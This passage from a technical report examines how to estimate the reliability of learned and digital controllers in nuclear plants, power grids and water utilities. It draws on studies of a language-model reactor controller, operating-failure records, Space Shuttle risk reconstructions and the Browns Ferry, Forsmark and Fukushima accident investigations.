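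Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, describes a learned controller that regulates the level of a chemical-industry tank for which a conventional controller was unsuitable. It reportedly worked perfectly once trained. Bye, who works at the Halden reactor research project in Norway, suggests that a nuclear plant could use such a controller if engineers confined it to a few inputs and outputs, tested it for that use, and relied on separate safety systems to handle the consequences of failure. Confinement limits the harm a controller can do and makes testing manageable, but a bad sensor reading can still reach the controller because the sensor is one of the permitted inputs.

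An analyst doing a PRA would want to convert the filter's scores into a failure probability. Shorthill and colleagues first treated one minus the average score as a constant failure rate per use. With an average score of 0.95, the chance of getting through 100 uses without an error is then e^(−0.05 × 100), or less than 1 per cent. They distrusted this formula, partly because software doesn't wear out, and preferred to treat the average score as the reliability. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers 100 uses and the second covers one. Both methods also need an average score over future inputs, and if that average is estimated only from the training data, the result describes the conditions the developers had in mind. The team calls the result preliminary for this reason.

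### A language model at the control rods

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to change the power of a simulated pressurised-water reactor. Given the current power and a target, the model writes six numbers, which set the position, timing and speed of two groups of control rods. The simulator carries out the command and reports the final power. The researchers trained versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated scenarios and ran each one 2,000 times:

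| Training scenarios | Within 1% of target | Within 5% of target | Runs more than 10% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

More data clearly helped. A simple formula with one setting got within 5 per cent of the target in 40.7 per cent of runs, and a formula with six settings did so in 75.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues say that neither formula represents the best conventional control, so the comparison shows only that the task isn't trivial.

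The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. By the testing formula, 2,000 runs without a severe failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 670. The customary figure for nuclear protection software is 1 in 10,000, and Bye puts the failure rate required for nuclear process control at around one in a million. Demonstrating that rate would take about three million runs without a severe failure. A fast simulator could perhaps manage that many, but they would all be runs of the same kind.

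The success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The best version succeeded in every medium and large power change but in only 86 per cent of small ones (under 10 per cent). If a plant made only small changes, the same controller would have a miss rate of 14 per cent instead of 2.6 per cent.

All 2,000 runs started with the rods in the same position. The model did not receive that position as an input, so it could not adjust to a different one. Lee and colleagues therefore trained another version that received the starting positions as an input, using 50,000 scenarios from the usual start and 50,000 with the two groups of rods swapped. This version missed the target by more than 10 per cent in 1.8 per cent of runs from the swapped start, where the worst miss was 21 per cent, and in about 0.1 per cent of runs from the usual start. The researchers attribute the difference to the simulated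 core, in which one group has six rod assemblies and the other has four, so swapping them makes fine control harder.

If a plant with this version had always used the first starting position and then began to use both equally often, the rate of severe misses would rise from 0.1 to 0.95 per cent. An analyst who had correctly measured the rate at 0.1 per cent, and who knew that nobody had changed the controller, would have no reason to revise that estimate.

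The new version also did worse than its predecessor on part of the old task. From the usual start, it came within 1 per cent of the target in 67.3 per cent of runs, down from 92.0, but it came within 5 per cent in 99.6 per cent of runs, up from 97.4. Whether the retraining was an improvement depends on how much precision the plant needs. In another trial, the researchers added an input that varied the time allowed for the change. When they trained only the connection for this input and not the language model, 52 per cent of the commands were invalid. Training both together fixed this, but only 22.4 per cent of runs came within 1 per cent of the target. Staff could easily miss such a loss of precision, although they would notice invalid commands immediately.

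Another limit is that the model gives a single command and gets no feedback on the result. An ordinary controller would remove many of these misses by measuring the power again and correcting its command. But a controller that acts repeatedly can also compound its own errors. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists accumulating errors among the risks of AI systems that observe, act and observe again. The survey covers power systems, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks, and finds the same gaps in all four, including no safety guarantees when conditions change and no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness. A buyer therefore can't easily compare how two learned grid controllers cope with a storm or a lost transmission line.

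Lee and colleagues claim reliability for the conditions they sampled and say their results do not cover faulty sensors, worn actuators or anything outside the training distribution. They propose the model as one component of a plant with other defences.

### A grid in which some operators have more choices

A controller can also meet new conditions because its neighbours have changed. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, RAND, 2025) studies this with a simplified model of an electricity grid. Some players generate power and others buy it for consumers. At each step, one randomly chosen player may change how much it generates or buys while the others keep their amounts fixed. Each player seeks its own profit, but all lose heavily if supply and demand don't match.

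Players usually choose well but not always. The probability of choosing option a is proportional to

e^(T × u(a)),

where u(a) is the player's payoff from that option and T controls how strongly players favour the best one. At a high T they nearly always take it, and at a low T they often take something worse.

Tapia and colleagues gave some players an advantage meant to represent AI. They tested four advantages separately: a wider choice of actions, more frequent turns, fewer lost connections, and a stronger tendency to pick the best option. For each advantage, they varied the number of AI users from one generator and one buyer to twelve of each, and ran every setting 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time.

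Only the wider choice that AI gave players caused trouble. Players without AI could consider only small changes from their current position, while those with AI could consider any change. With three AI users of each kind, the grid settled close to the best possible total payoff. From about six of each kind upwards, more and more runs dropped into a much worse state and stayed there, with losses roughly 280 times as large. A few players with a free choice did help the grid. When the researchers restricted everyone to small changes, the losses were about 60 times those with three AI users of each kind.

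The paper's explanation is that a player with a free choice occasionally makes a very bad one. The next player may be the wrong kind to compensate, may be unable to move far enough, or may make another mistake. Players restricted to small changes also make mistakes, but the others can compensate for them. This is emergent behaviour. Every player follows its rules throughout, so a fault tree listing each player's failures would be empty.

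It is doubtful how far this result applies to AI. In the model, the harm comes from the freedom to make large moves combined with some chance of choosing badly, and a person with the same freedom would do the same harm. A good AI system might have a wide choice and also choose better, but the researchers tested those two advantages only separately. They could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, whose published results did not include the better state. Their model also has no overloaded lines or cascading blackouts. RAND's public summary describes simulations of "a working power grid" in which operators without AI struggled to respond to the others' moves, but in the paper itself those operators steady the system.

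The practical suggestion still holds despite these doubts because it doesn't depend on the numbers. Tapia and colleagues recommend limiting the range of actions AI systems can take or keeping the systems away from critical points. For example, two water utilities that share a main could each limit how quickly their controllers change the pumping rate, so that a mistake by one stays small enough for the other to correct.

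### The practice that automation removes

If the filter rejects an estimate or a controller starts to swing, the fallback plan often calls for a person to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a weak point. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. People who only watch lose the practice they need to step in. When the automation fails, something unusual is probably wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than before.

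Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault. If the town's tank develops a slow leak, the controller pumps a little more and the level looks normal. The staff find out when the pumps can no longer keep up, and by then the leak is large. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

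Her argument affects the arithmetic of a PRA. The water example treats the frequency of stoppages and the chance that manual operation fails as independent. If a better controller stops once in fifty years instead of once in ten, the estimate falls from 0.001 losses of supply a year to 0.0002. But if the crew gets so little practice that its failure rate rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, the true figure is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, the same as with the old controller.

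Endsley and Kiris tested the effect of passive watching in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with an expert system that did none, some or all of the work, and then the system failed. Those who had understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. Understanding was worst under full automation and better when people still took part in the decisions. The researchers concluded that the shift from active to passive thinking was the most likely cause. This supports giving operators something to do, but the experiment measured the effects of a short session, not years without practice.

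The evidence on long-term loss of skill is more mixed than Bainbridge's argument might suggest. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. The study is too small to measure precisely how much skill they had lost, but it suggests which skills to practise. At the water utility, a crew might remember how to start a pump and still be slow to realise that the level gauge is wrong.

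Evidence from nuclear control rooms is disputed. Laboratory studies have tended to find that more automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning looked for this pattern among professional operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find it. Wickens and other researchers behind the laboratory findings replied that the study had used unsuitable automation and might have had too few participants to detect the effect. Trained crews with procedures and colleagues may well cope better than laboratory volunteers, but a small study that finds no effect is not strong evidence that they do.

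Bye asks whether people can still step in after a long period of monitoring, and whether a later generation could do so if it had never done anything but monitor and review. Studying today's operators can't answer the second question, because most of them learned by running equipment themselves, and later operators may have no such experience to fall back on. He nonetheless expects that people will always have a role in safety-related operation, because some design assumptions will turn out to be wrong. He suggests, while admitting the idea may be too wild, that an AI system could mix good and bad advice at random so that operators have to stay alert. Nobody should try this on a live plant before a simulator has shown that operators catch the bad advice.

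### What a simulator can show about a rare event

In a simulator, researchers can stage an event in an afternoon that might happen at a plant once in fifty years. They can repeat it with many crews, change one detail at a time and measure how long people take. This gives evidence about what happens once the event has begun, but not about how often it occurs, and it covers only events that someone anticipated and programmed.

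People in a simulator also expect something to go wrong. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams found that airline pilots responded well and consistently to emergencies presented as they had been in training. When similar emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots' responses were less appropriate and varied a great deal. Success rates from announced drills therefore probably overestimate how well operators would respond on a real night shift, at least where surprise matters.

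Small samples are also a problem. If 16 crews all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 17 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To support the utility's assumption that manual operation works 99 times in 100 at the same confidence level, its crews would need 299 successful drills in a row. At two drills a year, that would take about 150 years, and the crews, the pumps and the controller would all change in that time.

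Drills are much better at exposing large weaknesses. If crews respond too late to half of all silent failures, five drills have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one late response. The staff running the drill would have to hold the level reading steady while the tank empties, without telling anyone on shift. A supervisor would have to be ready to start the pumps before the town runs short.

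## What operating records show

Unlike drills, records from working plants can show how often controllers fail. US nuclear plants have kept such records for decades. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) searched two sets of these records for failures of digital controls. Liu and Ma work at Idaho National Laboratory and Lane at the NRC, which sponsored the study.

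### Forty-three reports in eight years

The first set is licensee event reports, which plant owners must send to the NRC after events that matter for safety. The researchers searched the 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023 for words such as "software" and "digital", then read the 206 that matched. Of the 43 that concerned digital controls, 23 described hardware failures and 20 described software failures.

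The share of reports about digital controls rose from 1.37 per cent in 2016 (five of 364) to 5.56 per cent in 2023 (eight of 144), according to NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*. The share rose mostly because plants filed far fewer reports about everything else. If the true rate of digital failures had been the same in both years, there would still be a 29 per cent chance that eight or more of the 13 digital reports fell in 2023. Plants had also filed eight such reports in 2018. The researchers did not test the trend for significance, and they had no count of how many digital systems the plants had installed.

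Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips (automatic emergency shutdowns), or 5.6 per cent. The number of reactors is known, so analysts can also calculate a rate here. With roughly 95 reactors running over the eight years, digital failures caused about one trip per 40 reactor-years. Turbine and feedwater controls appeared most often among the 43 events. EPRI's guide includes failures of these everyday controls in the frequency of initiating events, and the record suggests that analysts can do this reasonably well without knowing which chip or line of code failed.

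Half of the software failures came from wrong logic settings, configurations or setpoints. The published breakdown doesn't separate settings that were wrong from the start from those changed later. A European review of 25 events from 2013 to 2018, summarised in the NRC report, comes closer to making that distinction. The reviewers attributed 13 per cent of the problems to modifications and 23 per cent to operation and maintenance. The total of 36 per cent matches the older figure that Enzinna and colleagues cite for failures introduced after installation. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because the reviewers chose the events for the lessons they offered.

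About two thirds of the 43 failures were found during normal operation and about a quarter during tests. A failure found in a test may have existed unnoticed since the previous test, and a hidden failure that no test checks for is never recorded.

### Causes nobody identified

The second set of records is a database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. It also includes problems too small to report to the regulator. Liu and colleagues found 636 events from 1997 to 2023 that probably involved digital controls. Hardware contributed to 489 and software to 178, with 31 counted in both groups.

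The cause is unknown for 433 of the hardware events (88.5 per cent) and 109 of the software events (61.2 per cent). The database therefore can't show how many failures came from changes to a controller. Among the software events with a known cause, 16 came from programming errors, 12 from wrong settings and two from human error. Updates could be a minor problem or the main one, depending on how many of the 109 unexplained events followed an update. Liu and colleagues advise using the causes to decide what to investigate, not to estimate probabilities.

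The yearly count of digital failures in the industry database peaked at 57 in 2001 and fell to two in 2023. Much of the drop is probably due to a change in how plants report or classify events. Plants reported eight digital failures to the regulator in 2023, even though the industry database is meant to cover more than the regulator's. The NRC report instead suggests that better design and maintenance may explain the decline.

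### Failures divided by what?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. For older, mostly analogue protection equipment, the NRC has both numbers. Bistables, which switch when a reading crosses a limit, failed 55 times in 102,094 demands, or about 5 times in 10,000. The mechanical parts of reactor trip breakers failed once in 97,359 demands.

For digital equipment, the second number is usually missing. The industry database was set up for pumps, valves and generators, and plants report how often these start and how long they run. The database doesn't list software as a separate item or record how often it is called on. The records also don't consistently show how many digital devices of each kind the plants own. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can yet routinely produce failure rates for digital parts the way they can for pumps.

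Suppose the water utility's supplier knows that its pumping controllers stopped 12 times last year. That is 0.2 stops per controller if 60 were in service, and 0.02 if there were 600. An analyst without a customer list might count only the controllers that appear in the failure records. If 12 different controllers each stopped once, the analyst would estimate one stop per controller a year, which is 50 times too high if 600 were in service. The NRC report warns against a similar shortcut, which uses only the running hours of hardware linked to known software failures and so leaves out everything that never failed.

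Analysts can sometimes calculate a failure rate by gathering the missing data from other sources. Eide did this for two makes of digital protection equipment in *Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability*, collecting the number of plants, parts per plant and test intervals. In aviation, Oak Ridge National Laboratory counted 67 computer-related incidents in about 336 million hours of service, or one per five million hours. Reporting was voluntary, so the true rate is probably higher. But Oak Ridge reviewed seven failure databases for *An Investigation of Digital Instrumentation and Control System Failure Modes* (2010) and found the data were not good enough for its purposes.

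### Shared failures inside and outside the controller

Liu and colleagues also separate two problems that engineers tend to group together as common-cause failure. In an internal failure, the familiar kind, a single cause defeats redundant digital channels. In an external one, a single digital failure disables several different plant functions. For example, if the utility's controller also doses the chlorine and sends the low-level alarm, the town loses all three functions when the controller locks up, even though no redundant part has failed.

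The beta factor was designed for the internal kind and makes little sense for the external kind, because the pumps, the chlorine and the alarm share only a connection shown on the wiring diagram. Liu and colleagues recommend including that connection in the risk model. Doing so matters more with digital equipment, because a digital platform shares processors and data links among many jobs, while an analogue circuit typically did one.

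External failures are also more dangerous for a fallback plan. In the water example, the alarm calls the crew. If the alarm ran on the controller and nobody noticed in time that it had gone silent, every stoppage would cut off the town's water, raising the rate of outages from 0.001 to 0.1 a year.

Two older reviews tried to count shared failures, and their results appear to disagree. Brookhaven National Laboratory examined 618 event reports from 2005 to early 2016, found 97 that involved digital controls, and classed 18 of those as potential or confirmed common-cause failures. EPRI studied 322 events from 1987 to 2006. Of the 49 in safety systems, 27 involved a defect present in more than one redundant channel, but none of these defects disabled a whole safety system. The software defect that came closest was a flaw in a self-testing feature that could have blocked the signal for emergency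 cooling. Of the 273 events in other systems, 77 involved common defects.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Brookhaven included potential failures, whereas EPRI's reassuring result concerns actual ones. A defect in every channel does no harm until something triggers it in all of them. Safety systems seldom have to act, and EPRI acknowledged that there were too few demands on them for good statistics. Twenty years without a complete failure is encouraging, but 27 shared defects in 49 events suggest that this record is partly due to a lack of triggers.

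Brookhaven's 18 out of 97 is not a reliable estimate of the beta factor, because the 18 include potential failures that never happened, and a fault affecting several channels is more likely to be reported. If it were used as a beta factor of 0.19, the chance of losing two channels that each fail with probability 0.01 would be about 0.0019. That is three times the result with the beta factor of 0.05 that EPRI has since proposed.

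The reviews also differ on software. In an NRC review of events from 1990 to 1993, software errors were the largest group, with 30 of 79. EPRI found that software design was a minor contributor in safety systems, where hardware faults, human error and poor procedures mattered more. EPRI added that such databases contain many failures but very few successes. Engineers believe that digital feedwater controls have made plants more reliable, yet the databases include those controls only when they fail. That's a fair complaint, and a count of running hours would largely address it.

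### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

Records can also test a PRA's total risk estimate. After 30 years of Shuttle flights, NASA's safety staff in Houston used their latest risk model to calculate the risk of earlier missions. According to a press report copied on collectSPACE, a spaceflight history site, the chance of losing the vehicle and crew was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions. It was 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, which ended with the loss of *Challenger* in 1986. Managers at the time had believed the chance was 1 in 100,000, while engineers had thought it was closer to 1 in 100.

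The managers' figure did not come from a PRA, so it is weak evidence about the method. A better test is to run the later model with only the causes engineers knew about at the time. Everett and Dezfuli show that, by this comparison, the known causes made up only a small fraction of the risk early in the programme. The missing causes included the leaking booster seal that destroyed *Challenger* and the foam that fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. They say that omitted scenarios typically involve organisational problems or interactions between parts that nobody designed to interact.

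This compares an early model with a better-informed one, not with a count of accidents. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the reconstructed odds are right, the first 24 missions had only about a 7 per cent chance of all returning safely, as they did. Either the early crews were lucky or the reconstruction somewhat overstates the risk, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for the engineers' 1 in 100 to look right for those flights.

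*Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) shows that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps as experience built up, rather than declining smoothly. It could also rise, for example when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance. Neither a constant failure rate nor a curve that only falls can represent this. The finding is relevant to controllers because the water utility that runs its tank lower to save electricity is making the same kind of trade.

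### Predicted and observed core damage

Nuclear power offers a larger record. By the early 2010s, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had suffered three well-known accidents with severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. PRAs of American plants have commonly put the frequency of core damage somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, it is easy to work out how surprising the record would be:

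| Predicted frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% |

The record is compatible with the top row and very hard to square with the bottom one.

Papers published in 2016 made more careful comparisons. Suvrat Raju, in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, used Bayesian methods and concluded that the accident record rules out the industry's predicted frequencies with high confidence, under any reasonable assumption about how safety standards varied over time and between regions. Rose and Sweeting, in *How Safe Is Nuclear Power?*, estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years. With about 440 reactors in the world, that means a 70 per cent chance of at least one in ten years.

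Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, included many smaller accidents and measured them by cost. The rate of events costing more than $20 million fell substantially after Chernobyl, to about 0.003 per reactor per year. But the costs are extremely uneven. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. In the pattern the researchers fitted, the chance that an event costs more than x is proportional to

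x^(−α), with α between 0.5 and 0.6.

With a tail exponent of 0.55, events ten times as costly are only about 3.5 times as rare, so the rare events account for most of the total cost. A record with none of them will show costs far below the long-run average.

### What defenders of the estimates reply

An estimate based on only three accidents is very uncertain. For three events in 15,000 reactor-years, the 90 per cent interval runs from about one in 18,000 reactor-years to one in 1,900. The count also depends on whether Fukushima is treated as one accident or as three damaged cores. From Fukushima to the end of 2024, reactors ran for roughly another 5,500 reactor-years without a core melt. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, there was a 23 per cent chance of that happening, so it is only weak evidence against their estimate.

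Defenders also object to pooling different designs, since Chernobyl's reactor type was never used in the West and an American PRA does not cover it. The United States alone had had one such accident in about 4,000 reactor-years by the time of these papers. If the true frequency were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, there would be an 18 per cent chance of at least one accident over that period, so one would not be surprising. But excluding other countries' accidents also means excluding their accident-free years, which leaves the industry with too little experience to confirm its own estimate.

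A third reply is that operators fixed the weaknesses each accident exposed, so the old rate no longer applies. Wheatley and colleagues found a real drop in the rate of costly events, while Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. The first study covers more events, so it is the better guide to small accidents. Neither study provides much evidence on whether the largest accidents have become rarer.

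In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), the sociologist John Downer describes four ways people defend risk assessment after an accident. They say that the estimate wasn't wrong, that it was for a different kind of plant, that the operators broke the rules, or that engineers have since corrected the flaw. Any of these may be true in a given case, but if one of them is always available, no accident can count against the method.

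### Ranking weaknesses instead of adding them up

Many practitioners would willingly give up the total risk estimate. They use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) mainly to find out which weaknesses matter most, and for that the individual numbers only have to be right relative to one another. NASA planned to use the model described in *Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SPRA) Iteration 3.2* to spot emerging sources of risk and compare options for future missions. Azarm and Khericha found that aviation, chemicals, spaceflight and rail all use PRA to supplement fixed engineering requirements rather than replace them. A plant that must have a second pump regardless of the PRA's results is partly protected if the PRA is wrong.

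This defence is partly right. The water utility's second crew fixes a real weakness whether or not the list is complete. But the ranking omits silent drift, so it puts the float gauge last even though the gauge would be more useful. Everett and Dezfuli make the same point about spacecraft, where the subsystems that contribute most to the total risk may not be the ones the PRA ranks highest. A ranking also doesn't help with decisions that depend on how often failures happen, such as how many crews ten towns should share.

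### Accidents that nobody could have listed

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents can't be listed in advance. They happen in systems whose parts interact in ways that are hard to foresee and that are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In such a system, several small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody imagined. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

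Downer describes another route to the same difficulty, which he calls an epistemic accident. It happens when engineers rely on a belief that is false, although they had good reasons to hold it. Every test and calculation rests on beliefs that could be false, and nobody can check them all. He expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems. They are likely to recur until engineers correct the belief, so people can learn from them, but people learn little from one of Perrow's freak combinations, which may never recur.

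Critics of Perrow, such as Andrew Hopkins in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), object that his two features are poorly defined and that very few accidents fit the theory. Most have more ordinary causes, such as warnings that managers ignored. It is also easy to call an accident unforeseeable when somebody did foresee it but failed to convince others.

If Perrow and Downer are even partly right, their argument weakens the ranking defence more than it weakens the estimate of total risk. An analyst can allow for unforeseen accidents as a group by using the record of similar systems, as Everett and Dezfuli do, but can't rank an accident that isn't on the list. The remaining option is to limit the damage whatever the cause, either by loosening the coupling with a bigger tank or by monitoring the outcome with the float gauge.

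### Controllers with no history

Existing records are most useful for deciding what questions to ask about a new learned controller. They show that wrong settings are a common fault, that some failures are discovered only in tests, and that everyday controls can shut down a plant. They can't provide a failure rate for equipment that hasn't run anywhere, and the rate for ordinary digital controls is only a starting point for a guess.

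Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) attributes the reliability of airliners to enormous service experience with designs that change slowly, so lessons from old aircraft still apply to new ones. A controller that its supplier retrains every month lacks this continuity, so waiting for an operating record may not be enough.

Liu and colleagues propose better records, in which each entry would give the device, the kind of failure, its cause, how staff detected the failure and what else it affected. Their list leaves out the software version and the date of the last change, which would take very little effort to add.

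A supplier with 200 pumping controllers that each stop 0.1 times a year and are updated monthly would see about 20 stops a year. Update days make up 3.3 per cent of all days, so if updates were harmless, fewer than one of those stops should fall on an update day. Five in one year would be strong evidence of a problem. But drift has no specific date to compare with the dates of stops, and a silent failure is logged only if somebody notices it. To detect either, the supplier would have to check its controllers' readings against separate gauges.

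## Investigations of nuclear plants and power grids

Operating records usually contain only a line or two about a failure. After a serious accident, investigators may spend a year reconstructing a few minutes, and their reports can show what designers had assumed, what each device did and why the fallback didn't work. At each of the nuclear plants Browns Ferry, Forsmark and Fukushima Daiichi, a single cause disabled equipment that designers had treated as independent. In the 2019 power cut in Great Britain and the 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal, automatic devices made the disturbance worse by reacting to one another's effects.

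### A cable fire at Browns Ferry

The designers of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama gave each reactor several emergency cooling systems and ran their cables along separate routes. A risk analyst could then treat the systems as independent and multiply their failure probabilities.

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant were sealing air leaks where cables passed through a wall into the Unit 1 reactor building. They used a candle to look for draughts, and the flame set fire to the foam in the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, according to *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (1976), by an NRC review group. As the cables short-circuited, they sent false signals. Pumps started for no apparent reason and restarted after operators stopped them, while lights on the control panel dimmed or went out. Unit 1 lost all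 its emergency core cooling systems.

The routes were less separate than they looked. The review group found that cables for some indicator lights were electrically connected to the safety circuits. Engineers had considered the lights unimportant to safety and had not kept their cables apart, so damage to those cables could disable systems meant to back each other up.

The operators saved the core with equipment that nobody had classed as an emergency system. They opened relief valves to lower the pressure in the reactor, which let ordinary low-pressure pumps push water in. This supports the case for manual operation as a fallback for failures whose causes nobody has listed, but the operators had little margin, because for several hours that evening they couldn't work the relief valves from the control room.

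Nobody had altered the controls before the fire, and most of the pumps would have run with intact cables. A fault tree of pumps, valves and control circuits would have left out the foam in the wall. The Reactor Safety Study was still in draft at the time, and its final version added a rough estimate for such fires.

### Two power supplies out of four at Forsmark

The Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden had four parallel sets of electrical safety equipment, any two of which could meet the reactor's needs. Each set had a diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply, which was meant to ensure that instruments and controls never lost power. Its rectifier charged a battery from the ordinary supply, and its inverter turned the battery's output back into alternating current.

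On 25 July 2006, maintenance work in the switchyard outside the plant caused a short circuit. According to KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear industry's training company, the grid's owner had misjudged a safeguard that would have cleared the fault in 0.1 seconds, so the disturbance was much more severe than it should have been. The plant disconnected from the grid, and the voltage inside it dropped and then rose sharply. Within two seconds, two of the four uninterruptible power supplies had switched off automatically to protect their components.

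All four diesel generators started, but two couldn't connect to their circuits because connecting required power from the supplies that had just failed. An event report reproduced by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, lists a new power source for the generators' speed sensors among the planned repairs.

The same loss of power blanked out many of the control room's displays. The operators had no signal that half of the control rods had gone in, and inferred from the neutron detectors that the reactor had shut down. After 22 minutes, they restored power by hand to the two dead circuits. Until then, two working sets had kept the core cool, although the water fell to 1.9 metres above it.

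All four supplies received the same surge, and their protective settings came from the same supplier's recommendations, so their failures were not independent. If each supply had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing in a disturbance, at least two of the four would fail in about 6 of every 10,000 disturbances. In later tests, the supplier found that the protection worked as expected when the voltage was between 85 and 110 per cent of normal, but the surge went far beyond that range.

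Nobody planned for the other two supplies to survive. KSU thinks small differences between the circuits probably gave them a milder surge. An expert at the Swedish technical university KTH wrote in *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006) that the supplier's report did not fully explain why two units failed. Rolland and Schneider's shock model fits this case well, because a shared shock hit all four supplies and two withstood it. If each supply had an even chance of surviving such a surge, all four would fail in one surge out of 16.

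A change to the automatic protection also contributed. In 2005 the plant had replaced the devices that disconnect the main generators when the frequency drops too low. The old devices worked with the three electrical phases in any order, but the new ones needed a specific order, and the installers connected the phases in the wrong one. Nobody had recognised this difference, so the tests after installation didn't cover it. According to KSU, the diesel-backed circuits would have received power automatically if the new devices had worked.

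*Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), by the Swedish regulators SKI and SSI, classes the event as a common-cause failure. According to the report, nobody had foreseen the event, so the plant's safety analysis did not cover it. The regulators found other changes at Forsmark that tests had not checked properly. In October 2006, for example, wrong relay settings left over from a modification disrupted a test at the same reactor.

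How close the plant came to an accident depends on which further failures one assumes. In a joint assessment, the plant's owner and SKI judged that staff could have restored power by hand in time even if all four sets had failed. If no generator had connected and the regional grid had also been down, staff would have had 40 to 60 minutes to act, and some fuel damage could have followed. Core meltdown would have been very probable only after eight hours without power. These estimates assume that staff can find the right action while many of their instruments aren't working. Forsmark's staff did, partly because they had practised similar situations in a simulator.

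More than one reactor relied on the assumption. Oskarshamn 1 had a similar design and stayed shut until January 2007 while its owner rebuilt the system. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Country Regulatory Response to the Forsmark-1 Event 25 July 2006* (2011) warned that the weaknesses could be common to nuclear plants generally.

### The cooling system at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had a fallback cooling system that needed no pumps. Its two isolation condensers were tanks of water high in the reactor building. Steam from the reactor rose through pipes in the tanks and condensed, and the water ran back down by gravity. The system needed power only to open or close its valves.

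The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off the grid supply, the reactor shut down, and the condensers started automatically. They cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators began stopping and restarting one to keep the cooling rate within the limit of 55°C an hour. That condenser happened to be stopped when the tsunami arrived. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres, but the water reached roughly 14 to 15 metres. It flooded the emergency generators, the switchboards and Unit 1's batteries, which designers had counted as successive layers of defence.

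The condensers also had a protective circuit that closed their valves if a pipe broke, since a broken pipe would drain the reactor. The circuit also signalled the valves to close if it lost its own power, which is a sensible precaution when a pipe break is the main worry and other cooling is available. During the flood, the circuit lost power and sent that signal just as the condensers became the only cooling left. The valves inside the containment needed a different power source, which was failing at about the same time, so how far they closed depended on which supply failed first.

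With the panel lights out, the operators couldn't tell whether the condensers were working. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee found in its *Interim Report* (2011) that none of the operators on shift had ever run the condensers in service before that day. Managers in the site's emergency centre believed for hours that they were cooling the reactor. In the evening, some battery power returned and the lights showed that valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw a little steam, then closed one again because they feared the tank had run dry. By then the fuel had probably begun to overheat.

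The controls at Fukushima Daiichi had not changed and, as far as investigators could tell, did what their designers had intended. The official investigations disagree about whether the earthquake contributed to the accident. The Japanese parliament's commission said in 2012 that it could not rule out that the shaking had caused a small leak in Unit 1 before the flood. The government's committee and later the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of significant damage from the earthquake. If there was a leak, the flood was not the only cause of the accident, but the isolation circuit would still have hindered the fallback.

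Unlike the silent failures in the water example, this one involved a fallback that people wrongly believed was working. A utility might likewise assume that a backup pump is running because its controller started it yesterday. An event tree with a single fork for "backup works" leaves out an hour lost before anyone checks.

### Lightning in Great Britain

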